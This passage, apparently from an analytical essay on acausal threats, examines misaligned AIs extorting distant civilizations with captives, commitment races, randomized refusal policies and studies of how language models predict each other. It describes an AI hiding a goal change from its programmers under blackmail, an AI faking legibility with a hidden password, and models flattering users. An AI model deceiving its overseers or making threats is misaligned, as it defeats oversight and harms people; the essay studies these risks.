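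Soto also considers whether competition would eliminate agents that commit early to aggression. Such agents win or lose a lot depending on whether others back down, so over time they might do worse than more cautious agents, like gamblers who stake too much on favourable bets. But agents that always adapt to their opponents may be exploited and lose most of their resources. An AI that threatens distant civilizations would face little of this competitive pressure, because it already controls its own world and never fights the targets that refuse.

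### Committing before looking at the other side

A commitment influences only those who learn of it, so one defence is to avoid learning of it. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* suggested that a driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, so that her opponent would gain nothing by throwing out his steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the blindfold would not stop her opponent from seeing her. By wearing it, she also commits herself to acting on her prior and hoping that her opponent notices.

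*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* builds on this idea to propose that a superintelligence settle its own commitments before it simulates the other side. The post opens with a story about a peaceful civilization that doesn't do this. It simulates worlds that went wrong and finds a paperclip-making AI that knows some civilizations will simulate it. The AI promises these civilizations that it will one day simulate them in turn, and torture them unless they make paperclips. The peaceful civilization checks the AI's code, sees that it isn't bluffing, and complies. Eventually, the civilization agrees to die out so that the AI can have all its matter.

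They would have been safe if they had committed to refusing before they looked. But when both sides commit without looking, their demands may be incompatible. The post deals with this by letting the penalties grow with the size of the disagreement. In its example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the pie from the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. The shares settle at 47% each, so the disagreement wastes 6% of the pie. The extra penalty is meant to deter greed. Without it, a side could safely demand 70%, because it would still get 49% if the other stood firm.

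The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. If they guessed badly, the rule would be ruinous, since two sides that each demanded 60% would end up with only 20%. The rule also suits ordinary bargaining better than threats, because an AI that demands a planet and a civilization that will never give up anything under threat are much more than a few percentage points apart.

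The hardest case for the proposal is what the author calls a rock with an ultimatum, an agent so simple that others know they can't negotiate with it. The author at first argued that no such agent would have any power in acausal bargaining. Either it is as stupid as a real rock, or more intelligent beings created it, in which case others would deal with those beings. On April 13, 2025, the day after the post appeared, the author expressed doubts, noting that the solution requires both sides to decide on their commitments without accidentally imagining each other accurately enough to be influenced.

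The potentially fatal flaw the author conceded three days later also concerns rocks. If civilizations that refuse threats make an exception for agents that became rocks without knowing about it, those agents get their way.

A commenter had answered that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, even though the rock itself can't respond. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks, others would come to suspect every rock and refuse it, and the trick would stop working. The author found this hard to accept at first, because a refusal would have to influence an agent too simple to simulate the refuser, but later thought that a complex mind's decision might rest on simpler reasoning that even a simple agent could foresee. The author now thinks the commenter may have the better explanation of why commitment races would end fairly, but is less sure that they would. The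 author still thinks the graduated penalties could stop a small overlap from escalating into a disaster.

The captives' fate depends a lot on whether an AI understands the simple argument for refusing threats before it commits to making them. An AI that did would know that unconditional threats would mostly fail.

### Not thinking about distant minds at all

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, goes further and recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all, unless its designers are extremely confident in its robustness and values.

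The entry gives four reasons. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence closely enough is running one inside itself, and that superintelligence might find a way out. The AI might also conclude that it is probably in a simulation, and that the true causes of its experiences are whatever a distant superintelligence wants them to be. It might submit to blackmail if, for example, it worked out that a distant paperclip maximizer would do something terrible unless the AI changed its own goals to making paperclips and hid this from its programmers. Finally, a detailed model of an alien civilization could contain thinking beings, whom the AI might harm while simulating them.

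According to Arbital, no known task requires an AI with limited responsibilities to think about distant superintelligences. Preventing this would still take work, because a capable AI would naturally raise the subject, for instance when asked why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

In an objection that appears with the entry, a reader who is not worried by the danger argues that it would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that speculating about aliens had become a much better way to build a powerful AI. The reader says an AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the important question would be whether it judged its own robustness correctly, and its makers would have to solve that problem anyway. The reader adds that worries that sound crazy should meet a higher standard of proof, because weak ones make it harder to get people to listen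 to well-founded ones.

According to the reply to this objection, the entry is about an AI with limited goals but enormous computing power. Such an AI normally uses only a fraction of its abilities, and it could easily hold a model of a smaller but hostile mind with no such limits. The reply includes the concession that this would not be high on a list of dangers to explain to sceptics.

An AI that followed the proposal could not give in to acausal threats, because it would never infer that anyone had made one. A threatener that predicts its targets would treat this AI as one that refuses and leave it alone. But a threatener that doesn't predict would still harm captives over a demand the AI had never considered.

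The restriction could do more good in an AI that turned out to be misaligned. If the AI still never thought about distant civilizations after it took over, it could not threaten them. However, an AI free to rewrite itself might well remove the restriction. The 2025 post on commitment races recommends the opposite, steering AIs towards acausal trade so that even a misaligned one would have reason to avoid causing great suffering, since friendly superintelligences probably exist elsewhere. A civilization that wants to trade for the lives of captives also has to think about their captors eventually, and it would be safer if it settled its policy on threats first.

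## Whether refusers can be told apart from those who would pay

An AI that studies its targets before it threatens anyone has to tell refusers from payers. Both have a reason to look like refusers, since the AI will demand nothing from a payer it takes for a refuser, and captives suffer if it mistakes a refuser for a payer. Looking like a refuser is therefore weak evidence of being one.

### Why announcing a refusal proves little

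A distant civilization cannot announce to the AI that it would refuse, but the AI may find something similar when it models that civilization, such as a law against paying extortionists or a tradition of speeches about never giving in. Suppose the AI models 1,000 civilizations, of which 900 would refuse and 100 would pay. All the refusers have such a law, and so do 90 of the payers, who hope it will deter threats. Among the 990 civilizations with the law, 9.1% would pay, compared with 10% of the whole group. If the AI breaks even on a threat at a 0.1% chance of payment, the law protects the refusers only if none of the 100 payers has it.

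Programmers have relied on marks that are just as easy to copy. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Filan recalls a prisoner's dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated with any opponent whose code contained text meaning "I will cooperate with you". A program could contain that text and still defect, and Filan says the strategy doesn't quite make sense if one thinks hard about it. But he thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can't use much computation to analyze its opponent.

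A closer look may not help much either, Soares argues. In his story, humans have locked up an AI that wants paperclips, and they consider releasing it in exchange for half the universe. They don't fully understand its mind, but it looks trustworthy enough that they give it a 50% chance of keeping its word. That makes the deal worth a quarter of the universe on average, so they let it out. An AI that planned to cheat would have looked the same to them and been released too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that kept the bargain. Soares concludes that humans can trade with such an AI only if they understand it well enough to release the honest ones and no others. An honest AI has a strong incentive to make its mind legible to them, and an even stronger one to make its mind seem legible while hiding the part that matters.

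Soares doesn't apply this argument to an AI that judges distant civilizations, but it carries over fairly well. The misaligned AI making the threat is the judge, the refusers correspond to the honest AI, and the payers correspond to the cheat. This judge is in a stronger position than the humans in Soares's story, who are far less capable than the AI they are judging. He expects that AI to manipulate them long before any bargain is struck. A payer can't talk to the threatener, which may be equally capable. The payer can only arrange its own laws, institutions and software so that anyone who models them will draw the wrong conclusion.

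Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in a part of its mind that humans can't follow, and cooperates only with alien superintelligences that can read it. The humans mostly understand the AI's mind and assume that the rest is harmless. A civilization could likewise hide an exception to its policy of refusal so that only a very capable reader would find it. An AI that searched for exceptions and found none would then have learned little, because the civilization might have hidden one just well enough to escape its search.

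Refusers can set themselves apart by building an AI that has no means of handing anything over in response to a threat and is simple enough for a reader to check completely. A civilization that would give in could copy this only by becoming a refuser. Faking refusal works only against a judge with a partial view of the civilization. But a judge that has to guess what a distant civilization is like has only a partial view, and for many civilizations the part it can't see may include how they decide whether to give in to threats.

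The AI might try to identify payers by simulating them under threat. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, a post on the game theory of testing AI systems that also covers superintelligences and acausal trade, argues that a tester can't learn what an agent would do in a situation without building a test that looks like that situation to the agent. It adds that such tests get harder to build as the agent becomes more intelligent. A payer that could recognize crude simulations would refuse in all of them and pay only when it believed the threat was real, so the AI couldn't use them to tell it from a refuser. If the payer couldn't recognize a simulation, it would have to pay and give itself away, or refuse and risk the captives.

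Against an AI that predicts, faking refusal perfectly is no better than actually refusing, because the AI makes no threat in either case. Faking is better only if some AIs threaten without predicting, since the civilization could then pay those AIs and save their captives. A civilization that expects to face few such AIs has little reason to stay willing to pay. Many would-be payers may therefore become real refusers, though even a few remaining payers could make threats worthwhile for an AI that uses few resources to make them.

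### Giving in at a calculated rate

A target could also sometimes give in and sometimes refuse, as Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI and decision theory, recommends. He extends Yudkowsky's answer to the ultimatum game into a procedure for games in general. An agent first tries to coordinate on a fair division. If the other side insists on more, the agent gives in just rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by insisting.

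Samin's example is a game of Chicken in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each gets −100 if they crash. The fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves. He values it at 2 for each driver, so the one who swerves must get −1. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *q*, the committed driver gets 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the coin toss's 2 whenever *q* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. Samin therefore recommends swerving 97% of the time.

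| How often the target swerves | The committed driver's average | The target's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −100 | −100 |
| 90% | −5.5 | −10.9 |
| 97% | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| 98% | 2.9 | −2.98 |
| Always | 5 | −1 |

If a target swerves 97% of the time, a prediction that it will give in to a particular threat will nearly always be right, yet threatening it has a lower expected payoff than the coin toss. An AI can know only how often this target would pay, because its response isn't fixed, but the rate is all the AI needs to know. At 98%, the threat becomes worth making, so an AI that overestimated the rate by one percentage point would make a threat it should have avoided. An AI that had to count outcomes in simulations would need several thousand runs to tell 97% from 98% with any confidence. An AI that recognized Samin's procedure could instead calculate the rate from the payoffs.

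The policy works only if the threatener can't foresee the individual draw. Suppose the target consults a distant digit of π. An AI that can compute the digit will threaten only when the digit tells the target to give in. Most home-made sources of randomness would fail against a superintelligence, but a quantum event would work. One commenter on Samin's proposal suggested being unpredictable to one's opponent without being truly random, as states sometimes are in nuclear deterrence. That may be enough between governments, but it is a poor plan against an AI that might have a copy of the procedure.

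Distance adds a complication that Samin doesn't discuss. The committed driver finds out at once whether the other has swerved, but an AI that can't observe its target never learns the result of the target's draw, so it can't limit the harm to the 3% of cases in which the target refuses. At best, it could make its own draw and hurt its captives 3% of the time. It would lose about as much on average, so the argument against making the threat would still hold, but captives could suffer even though the target had given in.

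The rate also depends on how much the target knows about the resources the threatener would need to carry out its threat. Suppose a target believes that hurting the captives would take a tenth of the resources that the AI demands. It would calculate a break-even probability of 1 in 11 and give in slightly less than 9% of the time. If the harm in fact takes only a thousandth, the AI expects to gain about 90 units for every 1,000 it demands and to lose less than one, so a policy meant to make threats unprofitable has made the civilization a very good target. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright. An agent with some information can give in at a rate low enough that it is sure it isn't encouraging the threat. Civilizations that have to guess what resources an AI they will never observe would need would, on this advice, refuse almost always.

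Other policies would also protect against exploitation. A commenter proposed accepting any offer in the $10 ultimatum game with a probability equal to the share offered, so a $4 offer has a 40% chance of acceptance. The proposer then does best by offering half. Samin agreed that this works but preferred Yudkowsky's rule because it gives a $4 offer about an 83% chance of acceptance, which wastes much less money. He accepts a $1 offer more than half the time, compared with 10% under the commenter's rule. Civilizations following these two rules would both be protected from exploitation but would pay at quite different rates, so an AI that knew a civilization was unexploitable still would not know how often it pays.

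Another commenter doubted that the method would waste so little outside simple games. Agents in complicated situations may disagree widely about what is fair, and would then reject each other's demands so often that they might as well never give in. An agent could revise its idea of fairness after many rejections, but the commenter worried that this would make it exploitable again. This is much less of a problem with plain threats, because a civilization that wants to be left alone doesn't need a theory of fair shares to decide that giving the threatener nothing is fair.

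### Obstacles that nobody made

Samin applies his policy even to a stone with "Threat" written on it, where a stone is a player whose behaviour is fixed and whose payoffs the agent knows. A critic replied that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards her, or a charging animal too stupid to reason about her. This brings back the problem of agents that deliberately fix their own behaviour to get their way.

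Samin answers that it depends on how the boulder came to be there. If it got there regardless of what anyone expected drivers to do, swerving does not bring more boulders, so the driver should swerve. If somebody became a boulder, or sent one, because some drivers might swerve, it is a threat and she should treat it as one. This holds even if whoever made the boulder never thought about her in particular and only expected agents in general to get out of the way. Samin's agents also pay their rent, because a landlord who evicts a tenant to let the flat to somebody else is doing what suits him anyway, and isn't using eviction to influence the tenant. But the agents have to be sure that the landlord hasn't altered his own preferences to make it look that way.

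This sharpens the line between trade and extortion by replacing a vague default with a question about causes. On Samin's account, a civilization can pay an AI that will dismantle its captives for their atoms unless compensated, just as it would pay a landlord. But it should not pay an AI that came to value dismantling captives because civilizations pay to prevent it. By the time anyone models them, the two AIs might have identical goals and plans and differ only in their histories.

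The threatening AI can therefore adopt a disguise too, which makes its prediction harder. To predict how such a target will respond, it has to know which of its own features the target would attribute to a wish to influence others. It can't learn much from the target's past behaviour either. A civilization that has evacuated its coasts before every storm may still firmly refuse threats, and one that has never bought anyone off may never have been threatened and might give in if it were. To tell them apart, the AI would need evidence of how they respond to pressure that someone has created on purpose.

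Another commenter objected that threateners have the same reasons to commit to a threat as targets have to commit to refusing. The commenter allowed that cooperation among targets, for instance, might break this symmetry, but thought that other considerations could favour the threateners. If capable civilizations still disagree about this after long reflection, an AI can't identify the refusers just by asking what a wise civilization would do.

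### How well present AI systems predict each other

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems, mostly language models, predict one another. The experiments don't involve hostages, but some come quite close to the problem of judging a stranger's policy.

*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025), a research note from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, studies the subject most directly. It concerns agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. In a comment on a separate study whose main example was OpenAI's GPT-5, Chan distinguishes willingness to reason about such influence from the ability to do so successfully. A model may cooperate because it expects other models to reason as it does, and those models may then exploit it. Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. Cooperation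 at a distance between different models would need further and possibly quite advanced abilities. Similarly, an AI that assumed distant civilizations thought much as it did could badly misjudge which of them would refuse.

Language models have improved at the kind of reasoning that such predictions need. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested six models on three classic games from behavioural economics that reward players for anticipating what others will do. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 showed no substantial ability to do this. Three models trained to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1, often matched or beat human players. Much stronger models have appeared since. However, the models may well have been trained on text about these games, and the players were trying to anticipate people or systems shaped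 by human culture.

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines how many games a predictor must see an unfamiliar agent play before it can predict that agent's decisions. The study used 4,921 games involving 91 agents that students built for a contest in December 2025. All the agents ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash but differed in their instructions, control logic and fallback rules. They either bargained over several rounds about how to divide a sum of money or haggled over the price of an item, and they sent written messages with their offers. The predictor learned from decisions by 13 leading language models and from up to 16 complete games by the agent it had to predict. It never saw an agent's instructions or code.

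The system represents each decision as a row in a table, with columns for the offers so far, the round and the dialogue. A small language model also reads the game up to that point. The researchers discard its answer and add its internal activations to the row, and a statistical model then makes the prediction. To score predictions of whether an agent would accept an offer, they measured how often the system ranked a random accepted offer above a random rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5. In the games about dividing money, a version using Google's small Gemma model scored about 0.67 when given no games by the target and 0.83 when given 16. In the haggling games, its score rose from about 0.74 to 0.83.

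The zero-game figures are the most relevant here, because a threatener never sees a distant civilization do anything. A system that knew only how other agents behave did better than chance, but much worse than it did after observing the target. Greater intelligence alone may not make up the difference. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, the much larger model on which most of the targets ran, to predict the targets' decisions directly. With no games to study, it predicted acceptances in the haggling games no better than chance, and after 16 games it still trailed the best version of the smaller system by six or seven percentage points. In the bargaining games, its predictions of the size of the next offer were worse than guessing the average. Sharing a model with the target was therefore not enough to predict it. The larger model may have contained useful information that was missing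 from its answers, as the small models' activations did.

Shapira and colleagues point out that their games are simplified versions of real commerce, and that the method needs a relevant population of agents to learn from. A threatener would have to create that population by simulating civilizations. The contest also gave its agents no reason to mislead anyone studying them, but a civilization that feigns refusal would have one. A student's agent might bluff about how much it would pay for an item, but it had no reason to negotiate stubbornly for 16 games so that a researcher would misjudge the seventeenth.

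The MATS researchers Za, Panos and Cuhel examined more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. Their method used only five to ten calibration scenarios per model, and accounted for about half the variation in the model's behaviour in other scenarios (an R² of 0.51 on average, and 0.70 at best). They also found that models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own as with a copy of themselves. This matters for acausal threats because it suggests that a model's belief about how another agent reasons can change what the model does, even when the two are unrelated. But the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions, so a judge that knew only that its target aimed to be rational would not know which way to adjust its forecast.

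Other studies find the same mixture of regularity and variation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first, which makes them very predictable in such games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models across 38 games and found that they behaved similarly in competitive games, but that cooperation varied between providers and between generations of models. Refusing a threat has elements of both competition and cooperation, since it means standing firm against an opponent and caring about captives one will never meet. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which used trained classifiers to recognize strategies in models' choices, found that the wording or language of a game sometimes mattered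 as much as the model's architecture. If the same holds for advanced AI, knowing how a civilization built its decision-maker would not be enough to predict how it would respond to a demand in an unexpected form.

In all these experiments, the predictor had watched the target or learned from much the same human writing as the target, and often both. Neither was close to a superintelligence. The results therefore can't show how accurately an AI would predict a civilization it had never observed and whose culture it didn't share. A superintelligence might need far less evidence than these systems do, and a target with its own superintelligence might be far harder to predict. The experiments still give some reason to doubt that general reasoning about agents can replace evidence about a particular one.

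### How training changed one model's decision theory

A small change in training can also alter the policy that a judge is trying to predict. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, played prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. In one scenario, two stallholders at a fair had to decide whether to hold their prices or slash them. A causal decision theorist defects in these games, while an evidential one may cooperate because her choice is evidence of what her copy will do.

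For each scenario, the researchers sampled 16 responses, scored each one by its average result against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. This favours defection whatever the group does. If 90% of a large group cooperates, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors 1.8. Defection therefore becomes more common, even though a group of only defectors scores nothing. After 70 steps of this training on 32 scenarios, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory when asked for the correct theory. On 130 benchmark questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers switched from favouring only the evidential theory to favouring only the causal one, and 2 switched the other way. None of the training scenarios mentioned decision theory, cooperation or defection by name.

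A reader's comment on Redwood Research's *Reward seekers will probably behave* explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might have this effect. Given a fixed policy, the random choice of an action isn't correlated with anything else in the environment, so the action's consequences are just what it causes. But the reader adds that if two copies share a source of randomness as well as a policy, their actions are correlated, and training could then favour cooperation.

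In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a follower of causal decision theory pays a blackmailer once the letter arrives, because paying stops the publication. The same agent should refuse an acausal threat, because paying cannot affect captives it can never reach, unless it suspects it is inside the threatener's simulation, where its choice could affect the threatener. An evidential decision theorist might pay, because paying would be good news about what the distant AI had predicted and done. Training like Kimi's could therefore turn a payer of acausal threats into a refuser, while making it more vulnerable to ordinary blackmail. The experiment included no threats, so applying its results to how a model would respond to one is a guess.

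The researchers designed the training to produce the effect as easily as possible, think developers are very unlikely to train their products in scenarios like these, and have no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in practice. Commenters noted that developers want their systems to cooperate with each other, and that training that rewards a whole team for its results could have the opposite effect. So far, more capable models have favored causal decision theory less. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers.

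Such agreement between models from rival companies is weak evidence that capable minds converge, because both companies train on human writing that includes the arguments for functional decision theory. A distant civilization would have had to produce those arguments itself. One commenter also suspected that the models were telling users what they wanted to hear, since people who bring up functional decision theory usually like it. If so, a stated theory would be no better evidence of actual policy than a law against paying extortionists.

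Kimi's answers after training also depended heavily on the question. Before training, it never called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 20 attempts, and afterwards it did so 18 times. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it never said yes, before or after training. In its reasoning, it argued its way back to the forum's view that cooperation is rational. Someone who had asked only one of these questions would have been confident, and badly wrong, about how Kimi would answer the other.

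## How much error it takes for threats to reach refusers

An AI could tell refusers from civilizations that would give in almost perfectly and still threaten a great many refusers, if few civilizations would give in or if the AI loses little when a threat fails. The calculations below show how many. They don't come from a published source, and they use illustrative figures that nobody in the debate has offered as estimates.

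### When nearly everyone refuses

Suppose an AI considers 10,000 civilizations, of which 2%, or 200, would pay. As in Alice's threat to Bob, it gains 1,000 units of resources from each payment and loses 500 each time it carries out a failed threat, so it breaks even when the chance of payment is one in three. Its predictor correctly classifies 99% of payers and 99% of refusers. It identifies 198 of the 200 payers but also mistakes 98 of the 9,800 refusers for payers. About a third of the 296 civilizations it marks as payers are therefore refusers.

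The AI still gains by threatening all 296. It collects 198,000 units and uses 49,000 to harm captives, which leaves it 149,000 ahead. Although it threatens only 1% of refusers, they receive a third of its threats, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how often its threats fail.

If the predictor were right 99.99% of the time, it would mistake about one refuser in the whole group for a civilization that would give in, and refusers would make up about 0.5% of the civilizations the AI threatened. People who say that a superintelligence would rarely err probably have this level of accuracy in mind. An AI that considered a billion such civilizations would still threaten 98,000 refusers.

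Refusers can be safer with a worse predictor, as they were when Alice had no test for payers. If this AI's predictor were right 95% of the time, only 28% of the civilizations it marked as payers would pay, too few for threats to be profitable, so the AI would threaten nobody. Refusers are in the most danger when the predictor is just accurate enough to make threats profitable, which here is about 96%. The AI then threatens roughly 380 refusers, and fewer as the predictor improves further.

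### When failed threats cost little

Now suppose the AI uses 10 units instead of 500 to carry out a failed threat. It then breaks even when a civilization has about a 1% chance of paying. Since 2% of civilizations pay, it gains by threatening all 10,000 without modeling any of them. It collects 200,000 units and uses 98,000 to harm captives. Refusers receive 98% of its threats, even though its 2% estimate for each civilization is well calibrated.

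Each row below shows the policy that gains the AI the most at a given predictor accuracy, where *C* is what the AI loses when a threat fails. The gains don't subtract the resources the predictor uses.

| How often the predictor is right | Threats against refusers, *C* = 500 | The AI's gain, *C* = 500 | Threats against refusers, *C* = 10 | The AI's gain, *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 0 | 0 | 9,800 | 102,000 |
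| 70% | 0 | 0 | 2,940 | 110,600 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 490 | 185,100 |
| 99% | 98 | 149,000 | 98 | 197,020 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 199,490 | 1 | 199,970 |

When failed threats are cheap, even a mediocre predictor would spare most refusers, so they should hope that the AI bothers to use one.

### What a perfect model is worth

Whether the AI bothers to predict depends on how much it gains by doing so. Let *p* be the share of payers and *G* the gain from a payment. With a perfect model of every target, the AI threatens only payers and gains *pG* per target on average. Without a model, it gains *pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* by threatening everyone, or nothing by threatening no one, and picks the better of the two. The model is worth the difference, which is

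the smaller of *pG* and (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the AI would otherwise have threatened no one, the model lets it collect payments, and if it would otherwise have threatened everyone, the model lets it avoid threats that would fail.

In the example, a perfect model is worth 20 units per target when *C* is 500 and 9.8 when *C* is 10. If modelling a target uses up more than that, the AI is better off without the model. It then leaves refusers alone if a failed threat would lose it a lot, as when *C* is 500, but threatens them if it would lose little, as when *C* is 10.

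Even a small fraction of the AI's resources could support a lot of computation. If it demands a planet and would use a thousandth of a planet to harm the captives, a perfect model is worth up to about a thousandth of a planet per target. By Bostrom's figures for a planet-sized computer, a thousandth of one could simulate about 67 complete human histories every second. That might well be enough to recognize a civilization that would refuse under almost any circumstances, but it wouldn't be enough to repeat the long deliberations of a civilization with planetary computers of its own.

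The AI could also use one model for many targets. If a general argument about why advanced civilizations refuse applied to a million of them, the AI could put up to 9.8 million units into working it out. So it is more encouraging to think that refusal follows from simple principles than that the AI would simulate each target separately, even if both methods would be equally accurate.

### When refusing costs more than paying

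A target has to choose its policy with some idea of how often the AI is wrong. Let *f* be the chance that the AI mistakes a refuser for a payer, and *t* the chance that it recognizes a payer. Let *D* be the harm that an executed threat does, measured by how much the target would give up to prevent it. If the AI threatens every target that it takes for a payer, a policy of refusing costs *fD* on average and a policy of paying costs *tG*. Refusing is the worse policy when

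*D*/*G* > *t*/*f*.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, refusing is worse once *D* is more than 99 times *G*. For example, if the AI wants one planet and the civilization would give up a hundred to save the captives, the civilization does better by being a payer. If the AI were right 99.99% of the time, *D* would have to be more than 9,999 times *G*. The once-in-a-thousand limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case comes from the same comparison, with *D* at 1,000 times *G*. Against an AI that threatens everyone, *t* and *f* are both 1, so refusing is worse whenever the target values the captives more than the payment.

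The AI might try to exploit this by demanding less, since a smaller *G* makes refusal look worse, but it would also collect less from each payer. With the 99% predictor and *C* at 10, an AI that cut its demand from 1,000 units to 100 would need the share of payers to rise from 2% to about 20% to gain as much as before.

A civilization that gives in to threats may also face many AIs at once. At first this doesn't change the comparison between giving in and refusing, because a second threatener doubles the expected loss from either policy. But if a civilization could meet 1,000 demands and 5,000 AIs were threatening it, it could hand over everything it had and most of them would still harm their captives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses such "threat auctions", in which several extortionists compete over one victim, and tentatively concludes that they wouldn't work well. As a target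 faces more threats, it loses more by giving in, and a general policy of refusal looks better.

### Why refusal is a collective problem

The comparison between *fD* and *tG* treats the AI's behaviour as fixed, but the AI makes threats only because enough targets give in. A defender of refusal can reply that many civilizations probably reason in much the same way, so under logical decision theory each should choose as if it were deciding for all of them. If enough of them refuse, the AI stops making threats because so few targets give in, and a civilization then loses nothing by refusing.

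How rare payers have to become depends on the predictor. Threatening the targets that it marks as payers is profitable when

*ptG* > (1 − *p*)*fC*.

With the 99% predictor, *G* at 1,000 and *C* at 500, threats stop when fewer than about 0.5% of civilizations pay. Since 2% pay in the example, three quarters of the payers would have to become refusers. If *C* is 10, threats stop only when fewer than about one in 10,000 pay, so 99.5% of the payers would have to become refusers.

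The reply is therefore much stronger against threats that take a lot of resources than against threats that take few. A civilization might reasonably believe that most of the remaining civilizations that give in think roughly as it does, but it would be much harder to believe this of 199 out of 200, given DiGiovanni's point that agents with the same decision theory can differ in their priors and in how they model the problem. Some civilizations may give in because of an accident in the design of a single AI, and no argument that persuades the others would persuade them.

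A civilization that can't count on others to refuse faces a collective problem. Refusing makes threats slightly less profitable, which benefits every target, but the refuser alone is harmed when the AI mistakes it for a payer. If *D* is 200 times *G* and the AI is right 99% of the time, a refuser loses twice the payment on average, while a payer loses slightly less than one payment. Civilizations that act only for themselves therefore switch to paying, which makes threats more profitable. If nearly every civilization refused, the AI would make no threats, and the few remaining payers would be as safe as the refusers.

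*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion in general as a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from what others contribute and each is tempted to contribute nothing. It predicts that the agents most vulnerable to extortion will contribute more, other things being equal. The distant civilizations that care most about captives are the most vulnerable. They would gain the most from an end to threats, but they also have the most to lose by refusing while threats continue.

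Captives fare worst when some targets refuse and others give in, because the AI makes no threats if everyone refuses and has no reason to carry any out if everyone gives in. But captives still wouldn't be safe if everyone gave in, since every AI would have a reason to take hostages and raise its demands.

The threateners may have some interest in refusal too. If an AI wants paperclips, other AIs could threaten to destroy them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that such an agent might see its decision to extort others as making them more likely to extort it. An updateless agent could also reason that, before it knew its own position, it was as likely to be a victim as an extortionist. If it thought its decision was linked closely enough to those of others, it might never use extortion. This reasoning depends on the AI seeing other threateners as similar to itself, and it is weaker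 for an AI that is confident nobody can threaten it.

### Threatening every civilization at once

So far the AI has threatened each target separately. It could instead make a single threat to all of them, using the same hostages, and then it would only need to know how policies are distributed among them. If a million civilizations each had an independent 2% chance of paying, the number of payers would almost always fall between 19,600 and 20,400. The AI could predict its total income very accurately without knowing what any one civilization would do.

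The total would be harder to predict if civilizations reasoned alike. Suppose a single argument for refusing persuades either nearly all of them or hardly any. If the AI misjudges which, it will be wrong about nearly all of them.

The superintelligence also has to decide what counts as failure. It might harm the captives only if fewer than 19,000 civilizations give in. If its estimate is right, enough of them give in and it harms nobody, including the refusers' captives. But one civilization's choice would almost never decide the outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that each target would be tempted to refuse and hope that enough of the others gave in. A target that gave in would also risk seeing the threat carried out because the others had refused. The post suggests that this might make giving in less attractive. It also suggests, tentatively, that a single target could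 protect itself by splitting into many agents with the same values.

The AI could restore the incentive to pay by harming captives in proportion to the number of refusals. With eight billion captives and a million civilizations, it would harm 8,000 people for each refusal. If 2% paid, the AI would harm 98% of the captives, just as it would with separate threats. Each civilization would also have much less reason to pay, because its payment would save 8,000 people instead of eight billion. The AI could run more copies of its captives so that each payment saved more people, but that would take more resources.

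A refuser gains nothing against threats of this kind by making its own policy easier to read. It is safer only if the AI believes refusers are common.

### How much extortion there might be

In an exchange with Wei Dai about the value of a universe controlled by a misaligned AI, Greenblatt said extortion seemed unlikely to take up more than 5% of usable resources overall, weighted by how much people here care about them. He guessed that the marginal gains from acausal trade are larger, perhaps 10% of the value of our universe, but said he was "wildly uncertain" about both figures.

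He is optimistic partly because he thinks carrying out threats wastes resources. He also thinks an AI could probably avoid rash commitments in a simple way, by committing to act as if it had always followed whatever commitment process it later decides is reasonable. He doesn't think this is obvious, and Wei Dai is perhaps less optimistic about commitment races.

Greenblatt's 5% estimate concerns what threateners collect, which can be tiny even if they harm a great many captives. In the example where threats take few resources, suppose each of the 10,000 civilizations controls a million units. The civilizations that give in hand over 200,000 of the ten billion units, or 0.002%, far below his 5%. But 98% of the threats fail, and the AI carries them out. Refusers could therefore be the targets of most threats even if his figure is right or much too high.

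### Making a failed threat less harmful

If civilizations can't stop an AI from threatening refusers, they may be able to make the outcome less terrible when a threat fails. Safe Pareto improvements, in which DiGiovanni puts his hope, are meant to do this. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), they are safe because no player ends up worse off, whatever strategies the players started with. The players don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

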